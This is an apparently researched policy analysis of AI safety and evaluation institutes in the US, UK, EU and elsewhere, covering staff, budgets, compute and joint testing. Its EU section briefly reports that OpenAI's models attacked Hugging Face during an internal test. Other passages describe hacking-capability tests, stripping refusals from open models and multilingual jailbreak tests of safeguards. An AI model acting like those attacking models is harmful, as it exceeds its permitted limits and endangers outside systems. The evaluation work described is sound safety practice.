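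The White House also needs technical people. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by June the president's two main AI advisers had stepped back or were about to leave, and that Thomas Lind, the head of policy in Cairncross's office, was also about to leave. Three experienced testers in Cairncross's office would be well placed to explain what a model can do before the president's staff decide how to respond. Britain's experience is somewhat encouraging, because Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister while she was still the British institute's chief technology officer, and the institute kept publishing.

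So far there is more evidence for the critics' view. The White House removed a director because of a past employer, and its officials stopped most publication when two of them were reportedly already helping to run the centre. The gains in money and influence are still predictions. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI before anyone reported the planned move, but Congress has not granted it. However, the centre's independence was already limited, because it was always a small unit, with no law to protect it, in a department whose secretary the president appoints.

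H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into statute and calls for a study of whether to move it out of NIST, according to Transformer. Some members of the House science committee have considered placing it in the Department of Energy, War or State. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting business can conflict with testing American companies' products. Transformer suggests that a legal footing would give CAISI the stability to attract more talent. That seems right for candidates who fear another reorganisation, although a statute would not stop a president from replacing the director.

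### How many people are left, and what did the turnover cost?

Mahmood's figure of 20 to 30 is the only direct count of CAISI's staff, and it roughly agrees with the 22 to 33 people that the centre's funding can support. A third estimate comes from Transformer, which wrote in July that the British institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. The New York Times put the British staff at roughly 100, which would mean no more than about 33 at CAISI. This is the weakest of the three estimates because the British total is probably higher than 100.

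The best estimate of the centre's staff in spring 2026 is therefore about 25. The number was probably a little lower by November, because the Associated Press reported departures and the centre had stopped hiring. If the three officials move to the White House and nobody replaces them, it would fall to about 22. These counts exclude guest researchers and staff at partners such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, which have agreements to share tests or data with the centre.

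The table separates the losses that someone has confirmed from those that remain plans or reports.

| Date | Event | People | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kelly leaves as director | 1 | Confirmed |
| February 2025 | Plan to dismiss NIST's probationary staff | 497 across NIST | A plan, in Frazier; the institute's share is unknown |
| April 2026 | Burns loses the directorship | 1 | Confirmed, though Mitchell's sources say he had not started |
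| July 2026 | Fall resigns as director | 1 | Confirmed to Axios by the Commerce Department |
| October 2026 | Plan to move senior officials to the White House | 3 | A report relayed by CNA |
| By November 2026 | Other departures | Not stated | Reported by the Associated Press, on ABC News |

CAISI's confirmed losses are three people, all directors, and its budget stayed at $10 million throughout. Two kinds of damage don't show up in these figures, which make CAISI look stable.

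A small staff shrinks quickly once hiring stops. If people stay for two years on average, a centre of 25 has to hire about a dozen a year to stay the same size. With all six teams closed to applicants, it would lose about one person a month. Each team has only about four members, so one departure can remove a quarter of the people who know how to run a given set of tests. A larger appropriation would pay for replacements, but they would need time to learn what their predecessors knew, and some would have to pass security vetting first.

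The other is that nobody with authority has stayed long enough to plan. A director decides which dangers to concentrate on, argues for the budget and persuades senior researchers to join. Burns had no time to do any of this. Fall had only three months, including the June dispute over Anthropic's models, and Raman has an agency of several thousand people to run. The centre's budget is flat partly because the White House prepared its 2027 request before any of the three took charge.

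CAISI has kept working because of its technical staff, whom Transformer describes as some of the strongest in Washington. Of the 2024 leadership team, Transformer still placed only Christiano at the centre in July. If he is one of the three officials moving to the White House, the centre's testers would lose their most experienced leader while it has no permanent director.

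## How much compute can the institutes use, and is it enough?

UK AISI can probably afford the compute needed to test a new model today. A year of thorough testing in one field, such as hacking, would use up CAISI's likely compute budget. Both institutes have far fewer chips than the labs, but this matters less because testing a model takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train one. The bigger problems are that closed models run only on servers the labs control, and that good tests get more expensive as models take on longer tasks.

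### Three uses for compute

When an institute tests a closed model, the model runs on the lab's servers, so owning a supercomputer doesn't help. The institute's own machines send requests and host the target systems that the model attacks or repairs. The institute pays for tokens, the fragments of words by which labs measure and price what a model reads and writes.

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained network. An institute that does so can ask the model questions that nobody else sees, including secret ones, and can train out its safeguards without asking permission. These models are not far behind the best. AISI found in 2026 that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

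Training takes the most chips, and safety research needs it too. AISI's post-training team fine-tuned the models it had access to, according to *Research Scientist*, a 2025 AISI job advertisement. In October 2026 AISI published a study showing that filtering the training data of open protein models made them safer, but that fine-tuning could undo some of the effect. Researchers can learn this only if they have enough chips to retrain the models.

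### What UK AISI can use

The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to "over £1.5 billion of compute" in the AI Research Resource and the national exascale programme. That sum is the price of a national programme for universities, start-ups and public bodies, not the institute's own allocation, and it may be out of date. In late 2023, the Sunak government's plans for public computing totalled a little over £1.5 billion, but the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of them in August 2024 and later replaced them with its own.

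Ministers promised the institute priority access in 2023, when the programme had almost no computing capacity available. The minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that neither of the programme's two machines had been fully working in July 2024. Isambard-AI in Bristol was still under construction, and Dawn in Cambridge was offering early users about 400 Intel chips. Both opened as a national service in July 2025, Isambard-AI with 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn with 1,024 Intel chips. These chip counts had not changed by April 2026.

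DSIT and UKRI's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025) puts the government's investment in the two clusters at about £350 million by 2030. Isambard-AI accounts for £225 million of public money, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

Cambridge has since gained a third machine, Zenith. The government spent £36 million to increase the site's computing power sixfold with AMD chips, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). It is unclear whether Dawn is still available. Cambridge University Hospitals reported that Zenith replaces it, but the University of Cambridge still lists both, and in July DSIT (2026) counted Dawn among the current machines.

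The government does not seem to have published the institute's share of this compute. A UK government policy paper on public computing guarantees "dedicated tracks" for the institute and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British start-ups, and lets each divide up its own capacity. It gives no percentage or number of hours for either.

What other users get gives some idea of scale. A first-time academic user can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU hour), a small company for up to 20,000, and a start-up backed by the Sovereign AI Unit for up to a million. Isambard-AI can supply

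5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours a year

so a million hours is about 2% of a year's capacity. Suppose the institute had a tenth of the machine. It would have about 545 chips running all year. If Isambard-AI lasts five years, a tenth of its £225 million cost comes to £4.5 million a year, before electricity and staff. That is a useful addition to a budget of £66 million, but it is a long way from £1.5 billion.

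A share of that size would be plenty for running open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Each of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 11 chips could hold the model, and 16 would leave some spare memory for running it. At 16 chips per copy, a tenth of the machine could run more than 30 copies at once.

The institute also rents computing power from Amazon. Tech Nation's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, an AISI job advertisement, describes training, fine-tuning and running models on Amazon's cloud, with quotas for chips and strict custody of model weights. The institute may well do much of its daily work on these rented machines, because they are available at short notice and a shared supercomputer with a queue may not be. It doesn't publish how much it spends on them.

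Ministers plan to spend up to £2 billion on more public computing, including a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource by 2030. The government also intends to add a cloud service, which would suit testers better than another large machine. The institute's share of this computing has not been published.

### What CAISI can use

Even less is public about CAISI's compute. The Institute for Progress's cost model implies that CAISI spends $0.7 million to $1 million a year on it, but that range is an assumption, not a figure from CAISI's accounts.

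CAISI has several possible sources of compute. NIST runs computing clusters for its own laboratories. The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the world's largest public machines, such as Aurora near Chicago. Aurora has 63,744 Intel chips from the same family as Dawn's 1,024. The department belongs to the TRAINS taskforce that CAISI chairs, but there is no public record of time on Aurora or its sister machines for testing frontier models. Physicists, climate scientists and weapons designers also use those machines and book them long in advance, whereas a tester may get only a few weeks' notice of a new model.

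Commercial cloud is easier to use, and CAISI needs something like it to assess Chinese open-weight models. Sending test questions to a Chinese company's servers would show the company what the US government was looking for. But CAISI's loan from the Technology Modernization Fund has ended, so it has to pay for cloud services out of its $10 million.

Compute for classified work is even harder to get. Mahmood reports that a shortage of classified computing delays or ends AI projects across US agencies. A tester who wants to combine an open model with classified information about nerve agents, for example, needs chips inside a secure facility and can't use ordinary cloud services or a lab's own servers. The NSA and the Energy Department have such facilities, but as far as is publicly known, CAISI does not. That may help explain why the June 2026 order gave the NSA responsibility for classified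 benchmarks.

### Why a cheap test can miss a dangerous ability

Testers usually stop an AI agent's attempt at a task once it has used a set number of tokens. Token use quickly reaches the millions because the agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. Until late 2025, a low limit did little harm because most models got stuck early and kept failing when given more tokens.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had changed. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's software condensed the earlier work to let the agent continue.

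The newer models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers in the field typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the model could not do them.

Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. As a formula, where B is the number of tokens per attempt,

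success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B)

AISI gave the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If that rate held, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, or roughly 650 million tokens per attempt. The gains must eventually shrink, because no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks.

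AISI acknowledged that the study covered only hacking, that its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that some of the gain may have come from the software around the model. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a related AISI paper, found a similar pattern on longer attacks. It tested seven models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to fully compromise, and on a smaller industrial system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This required no particular skill from the operator, so a criminal with money could do the same.

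AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens using the 80% time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes four times out of five. For the best models, the larger budget raised the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly two hours to 14. The growth trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, with the small budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every three months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

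The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the rest. In May, AISI had written that the longest task in its suite would take a person 12 hours. Unless it added longer tasks in the following weeks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond its longest task.

Small token budgets mislead because they cut off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that worry a government most. AISI compared 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found that the longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs, even in the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. No model finished the 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The increase from an hour to a week looks too steep, because AISI's fitted curve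 implies that a 40-hour task needs at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which would usually mean hundreds of millions.

The effect is much weaker in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five public tests, with five attempts per task under each of two conditions. They compared scores at the budget testers usually allow with scores at a much larger one.

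| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
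| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Where the usual budget is a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of that range. This explains an apparent conflict with the July briefing, which reports that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Many testers already allow more than a million tokens on those tests, so their scores already include most of that gain. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

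Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is not very realistic, because it depended on feedback that a person with a hard chemistry question wouldn't have. The larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, and by 8.3 points without that help. For cyber tests, getting feedback is close to real life, because a hacker can see whether an attack worked.

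Large budgets therefore matter most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, coding and mathematics. Asking a model for laboratory advice is closer to HealthBench, on which every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. If scores on biological and chemical tests level off too, this testing needs experts more than tokens. Nobody seems to have checked this on the institutes' own biology tasks, and a biology agent that writes software and checks the output might benefit from a larger budget, as hacking agents do.

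Even in hacking tests, extra compute helps only if the tasks are hard enough. AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens each. A bigger token budget would reveal little more on those tasks, so the institute has to spend its money on people who can write harder ones.

### What a thorough test costs

The March study gives enough figures to estimate the cost of testing. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. The suite of hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues drew on has 71 tasks, and AISI ran each one five times. The table combines these figures with assumptions of ten set-ups (different prompts, tools and settings), two versions of each model (the public one and one without refusals) and one new model a month.

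| What the institute tests | Attempts | At $10 each | At $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one set-up | 355 | $3,550 | $21,300 |
| Ten set-ups | 3,550 | $35,500 | $213,000 |
| Two versions of the model | 7,100 | $71,000 | $426,000 |
| Twelve models a year | 85,200 | $852,000 | $5.1 million |

A single sweep takes little compute, and it is enough to plot the whole curve of success against budget, because testers can see from one long attempt whether the model would have succeeded within any smaller budget. Testers use much more compute when they repeat the sweep many times during elicitation.

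UK AISI could pay the average bill with about 1% of its £66 million budget, and the highest with about 6%. The average bill is about as large as CAISI's whole estimated compute budget. That bill covers only one field, and CAISI is also supposed to test for biological and chemical dangers and assess Chinese models. CAISI could save money by trying out set-ups on short tasks and using only the best one or two for long attempts, but it would then have to guess from the short tasks which set-up works best on long ones.

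Longer tasks would cost more. AISI said in its July briefing that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. At AISI's prices, a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200. If all 71 tasks used that many tokens, the yearly programme in the table would cost between $17 million and $102 million, and the upper figure is more than UK AISI's entire budget.

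These prices are also uncertain because they come from models available in late 2025 and early 2026, and the strongest new models usually cost more per token. But prices for a given level of ability fall quickly, and AISI expects large budgets to become affordable to more people, including those who want to misuse the models. The institute is trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones and to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's admission that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

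A lab's evaluation team pays less for the same test because its costs are electricity and the use of chips the company already has. An institute that buys tokens at the public price also pays for the lab's research and profit. The labs don't publish their margins, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

### Do the labs' larger clusters matter?

Amazon said in October 2025 that it had built a cluster of nearly half a million of its own chips for Anthropic. That is about 90 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, though each is less powerful. The labs have expanded since then. The gap in electrical power is even larger, as Isambard-AI draws between 5 and 7 megawatts, while the British government's policy paper describes AI campuses under construction abroad that will each exceed 1,000 megawatts. The planned twentyfold expansion would give Britain the equivalent of about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's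 chips by 2030, well short of what Anthropic had from one supplier in 2025.

These ratios matter a great deal for training. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about eight months, and frontier models have grown since. The University of Bristol writes that a million GPU hours can help to train "state of the art AI models", which may be true of small, specialised ones.

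Testing is much lighter work. Suppose an institute ran the 71 hacking tasks on an open-weight model, five times each, and every attempt used its full 50 million tokens. That makes 17.75 billion tokens. If 16 chips could process 5,000 tokens per second, which is a cautious guess because most of those tokens are repeated text that the chips can handle cheaply, the job would take

17.75 billion ÷ 5,000 ≈ 3.55 million seconds, or about 986 hours

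on 16 chips, which is roughly 15,800 GPU hours. A small British company can apply for more than that. Meta's training run used as much computing as nearly 2,000 such tests. An institute with a tenth of Isambard-AI could finish the job in little more than a day.

The labs' size still gives their testers some advantages. A lab can fine-tune a model on the hardware where it already runs, whereas an institute can fine-tune a closed model only as far as the lab's servers and rules allow. A lab can also test a safety method on the newest kind of model, while an institute must use an open model several months older and hope that the result carries over. This is a real disadvantage in alignment, Irving's field, but a small one when checking whether a finished model can hack a network.

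The lab's capacity can also become a bottleneck for the institute. Using the same 17.75 billion tokens in a two-week test of a closed model would require nearly 15,000 tokens per second around the clock, for one set-up. The lab has to set that capacity aside while it is preparing for a launch and needs its chips for its own tests. Even a well-funded institute could therefore find that a limit on requests determines how thoroughly it can test.

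### Compute that the labs give away

The British Budget of October 2026 made the dependence on labs more visible. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies will provide the AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits for research on biological threats, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*.

AISI's highest price is $60 for an attempt of up to 50 million tokens. At that price, £200 million (about $268 million) would pay for more than four million attempts, far more than any plausible testing programme needs. This makes credits an attractive way to address a shortage of compute.

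Unlike money, credits work only on the donor's models, so institutes cannot use them to buy chips, test open-weight models, or compare the donor's model with a competitor's. The donor sets the prices and usage limits. Unless the agreement forbids it, the donor can also see the requests, so biosecurity tests would show it which threats worry the government. In 2023 the labs promised the British government not to log its tests, but the terms of the new credits are not public.

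A lab that pays for its own evaluation has some influence over the evaluator, whether or not it uses it, because a tester who needs next year's credits has a reason to be tactful. There is no evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason. Drug companies also help fund their regulator, through fees that cover almost half of the FDA's budget, but Congress sets the terms of those fees in law, and a company cannot reduce them because it dislikes a decision. A lab can let a voluntary promise lapse, as OpenAI reportedly did with the computing power it had pledged to its own safety team.

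UK AISI could afford to pay for its own tokens, at least for tasks of the present length, since even the highest cost estimate for hacking tests is about 6% of its budget. It does not seem to have said whether it already does. CAISI would have to choose between accepting free tokens from the labs and running smaller tests, unless Congress gives it more money.

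## How do the institutes of other countries compare?

Most other institutes are much smaller than UK AISI, and only the European Union has both a sizeable testing team and legal power over the labs. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office has about 40 people, well under half of UK AISI's technical staff. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. The other institutes whose budgets are known have less money than CAISI. They mostly fund research, write guidance and pool their few specialists in joint tests.

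### Nine institutes side by side

The sums for countries outside the EU are what governments announced around the time they set up their institutes, so they may be out of date. The dollar figures are rough conversions. A dash marks a missing figure, which the government may still have published. Compute has no column because no comparable figure is known for any of the nine.

| Institute | Staff | Money | Powers over companies |
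|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 36 to just over 40 (mid-2026) | About €3m a year for outside testing (from 2026) | Can demand information and access, order safeguards or withdrawal, and fine (since August 2026) |
| Japan | – | – | None of its own |
| Singapore | – | S$50m for the host research centre (2022), about $8m a year if spread over five years | None |
| Canada | – | C$50m over five years (2024), about $7m a year | None |
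| South Korea | Plan for about 30 (2024) | – | None of its own; the science ministry can fine up to 30m won, about $20,000, after a grace period |
| France | Staff of existing state bodies (2025) | – | None of its own |
| India | Staff of partner institutions (2025) | About $2.5m in total for its strand of the national AI mission (2024) | None |
| Australia | – | A$29.9m (2025), about $5m a year if spread over four years | None of its own; advises regulators |
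| China, association of existing institutes | Staff of member institutes (2025) | – | None of its own; the internet regulator vets public chatbots |

France, India and China built networks instead of new organisations, so their staff are hard to count. The French institute, INESIA, coordinates the work of the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a measurement laboratory and a government data-science unit. The specialists stay on the payrolls of these four bodies and do other work too. The "safe and trusted" AI strand of India's national AI mission gets about 0.2% of the mission's money.

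World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a Beijing safety institute co-led with a Cambridge researcher, rated 24 countries on public evidence up to August 2026. Most scored well on institutions and organisation but lower on technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. Chinese AI companies contributed to the report, and the ratings leave out secret work. Still, the lower evaluation scores fit the table, where most of the institutes have a name and a host but no known team of testers.

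### The EU AI Office: new powers and few testers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied to new models since August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The office can now demand documents and access, test a model itself and interview a company's staff. If it has a serious and well-founded concern about a "systemic risk", such as help with a biological attack or loss of control over a model, it can order new safeguards or take the model off the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting.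 For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, more than six times UK AISI's yearly budget.

These powers are weaker before a model's release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites the New York Times' reading that the Act generally exempts testing at that stage, so the attack OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face during an internal test in July fell into a grey area. UK AISI cannot compel anyone, but the labs let it test models before release. The EU does get some warning, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk.

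Counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July, and the article based on Politico gave 37. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The New York Times reported about 40 in September. A few departures, or a different rule for counting borrowed staff, would explain the differences.

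Virkkunen added that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies about 20 to 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI. Even this comparison may overstate the EU's capacity, since a background in cybersecurity does not necessarily include experience of elicitation.

The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than planned. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months before the rules began to apply, the German MEP Axel Voss counted only around 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act. Later in 2025 the total passed 125, and the office planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would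 have brought the total to at least 160, but Virkkunen's figure for 2026 was still "more than 140".

Voss also put the British institute's staff at more than 150, but the New York Times counted roughly 100 a year later, so his comparison probably overstated the British lead at the time.

The EU's AI Office is adding posts, though not all of them are for testers. In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 people, partly to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies try out AI systems. In the summer of 2026 the Commission advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027 (the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026)). The posts are for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, and will be split between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.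 The two units had 71 people in total, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the safety unit gets half of the new posts and nobody leaves, it will have about 60 people at the end of 2027.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported "an additional 38 people" as enforcement began. That number is close to both the size of the existing unit and the number of posts for 2027, so AP was probably referring to one of those rather than to further recruits.

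The terms of the 2027 posts would put off many researchers with lab experience. Contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. The posts also depend on budgets that the EU has yet to settle. Applicants must know two EU languages, pass a general recruitment test and be EU citizens, which rules out American and British engineers, whom UK AISI can hire and would pay more. At least two of the office's staff had left for UK AISI by 2025, according to Transformer.

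The safety unit also had no permanent head for its first year and a half, during which Lucilla Sioli, the head of the whole office, ran it. In December 2025 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse for the post. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and two decades of experience in digital policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. The office still had no lead scientific adviser when Bertuzzi (2025) reported the choice.

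### How the EU buys in its testing

Because the unit is small, it pays outsiders to build many of its tests. In May 2025 the Commission opened a €9 million tender, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover one danger each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader effects on society. The sixth buys software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

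For each danger, the contractors hold workshops with the AI Office on risk modelling and capability thresholds. They build tests that only the Commission will see, adapt public ones, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies on request. They also brief the office on new models and incidents. This work covers nearly every step of an evaluation, so officials mainly choose what to test and judge the results.

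The EU's contracts for outside testing are modest. A forum post encouraging safety groups to bid, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the weapons lot at €1.8 million, hacking at €2 million, loss of control at €1.8 million and manipulation at €1.2 million, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two lots. The weapons contract lasts three years (FAR.AI Staff, 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). If the others do too, the EU is spending about €3 million (roughly $3.5 million) a year on outside testing. The hacking lot comes to about $770,000 a year, less than the $852,000 that the tokens for a year of thorough hacking tests would cost at UK AISI's average price. The Commission would have to get free access to the models or test them less thoroughly.

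Outsourcing the tests also took time. In February 2026, nine months after the tender opened, the non-profit research group FAR.AI announced that it had won the weapons lot. Labs had released many new models in the meantime. An institute with its own staff can start work on a new threat the same week. But the three-year contracts cover short-notice requests, so the delay should matter less from now on.

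The contracts also show that few people can do this work. FAR.AI's partners on the weapons lot are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three more organisations are subcontractors. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISI for the same kind of tests (SecureBio, 2026). Hiring the same specialists saves the US and the EU from having to train their own, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, both may miss it.

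The EU AI Office also gets advice from other outsiders. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* describes a 60-member Scientific Panel whose members serve for two years and advise on matters such as evaluation methods. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the office too. Neither adds many full-time testers, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even thinner than the office's staff.

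### Canada and Australia: small budgets, borrowed expertise

Canada's institute shares the initials CAISI with the American one but works quite differently. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It spends much of the money through two existing bodies: CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics, and the National Research Council, which carries out projects for the government.

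This suits a country with strong universities and little money for a new agency. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is the best-known example of what Canada can contribute. Mila, the institute he founded, helped deliver the first two editions of the report, and UK AISI hosts its secretariat, according to *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology.

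Grants are a poor way to test unreleased models, however. Professors usually cannot set aside their other work for two weeks before a lab's launch, and labs have less reason to trust a university group with an unreleased model than a government team. Canada also has no law requiring companies to cooperate, since its AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Canada's approach is therefore better suited to developing new safety methods than to checking a lab's claims about a particular system.

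Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and opened it in 2026, more than two years after Britain's. It is meant to monitor and test advanced AI and advise existing regulators, who keep the legal powers. If its A$29.9 million has to last four years, it has about US$5 million a year. Under the Institute for Progress's cost model for CAISI, that would pay for about 11 people, though the true number is probably higher because Australian salaries are lower.

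A new institute can save money by reusing other people's work. UK AISI publishes Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so a new institute does not have to write its own. Australia's agreement with Britain allows staff exchanges, which would help more with elicitation, a skill people learn mostly on the job. A dozen Australians could learn the British method this way, but they could not cover every field in the British programme.

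### Is $10 million and a few dozen staff typical?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, write that the institutes in the international network have an average budget of $10 million and "staffs of a few dozen people". They cite no source for either figure, and the budget figure is too low. They count eleven members, so their average implies a total of $110 million. UK AISI has $89 million and CAISI has $10 million, which would leave $11 million for the other nine, but Canada and Singapore alone have about $15 million.

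The figure is more reasonable as a description of a typical member, since Britain pulls the average up and the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian sums in the table are all below $10 million. The claim about staff is even better supported. CAISI has about 25 people, the EU's safety unit has about 40, and South Korea planned for about 30.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard use these figures to argue that the institutes are small and look only at frontier models, so nobody checks the systems that already decide who gets welfare payments or medical attention. They go too far in writing that the institutes' mandates include no monitoring after release, because the AI Act gives the AI Office that job for general-purpose models. But they are right that most of the institutes do not examine welfare or hospital systems.

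### Joint testing

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a founding member. According to the OECD, the AI Office represents the European Commission in the network.

Joint testing makes sense when each member has something the others lack, and language is the clearest example. In 2025 Singapore's institute led an exercise with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea to find out whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They translated more than 6,000 prompts across five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches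 of privacy, theft of intellectual property, and jailbreaks. Both a language model and people graded the answers.

Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The automatic grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so an institute that tested in Telugu and trusted the automatic grades could reach the wrong conclusion even with good prompts. The participants recommended adapting prompts to local culture instead of translating them word for word, testing the grader's instructions more thoroughly, and giving human graders clearer guidelines.

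Dividing the work among institutes kept each one's share small. Nine languages needed translated prompts, about 670 each, and two models gave about 1,300 answers per language. At two minutes an answer, one person could grade one language's answers in a little over a week. A single institute doing all of this would have needed fluent, trained graders in ten languages. A lab could easily pay for those graders, but it might not know which local laws or slang matter.

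The exercise is less informative about the most dangerous models. Open-weight models are convenient for nine governments to test together, but neither of the two was the strongest available at the time. Institutes that test unreleased closed models do so under confidential agreements and cannot simply share them with partners. Members also have reason to keep their best tasks private. The network is therefore better suited to sharing methods than secret tests or early access to models.

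In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. As before, the participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests consistently, and did not try to rank the models. In February 2026 the network published areas of agreement on how to run automated evaluations.

The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name resembles that of CAISI, which dropped the word first, so the American change probably prompted this one. The United States did not leave the network, as NIST published the February agreement, according to the World Internet Conference. But it did not take part in the multilingual exercise, although American testers helped run the network's first pilot in November 2024.

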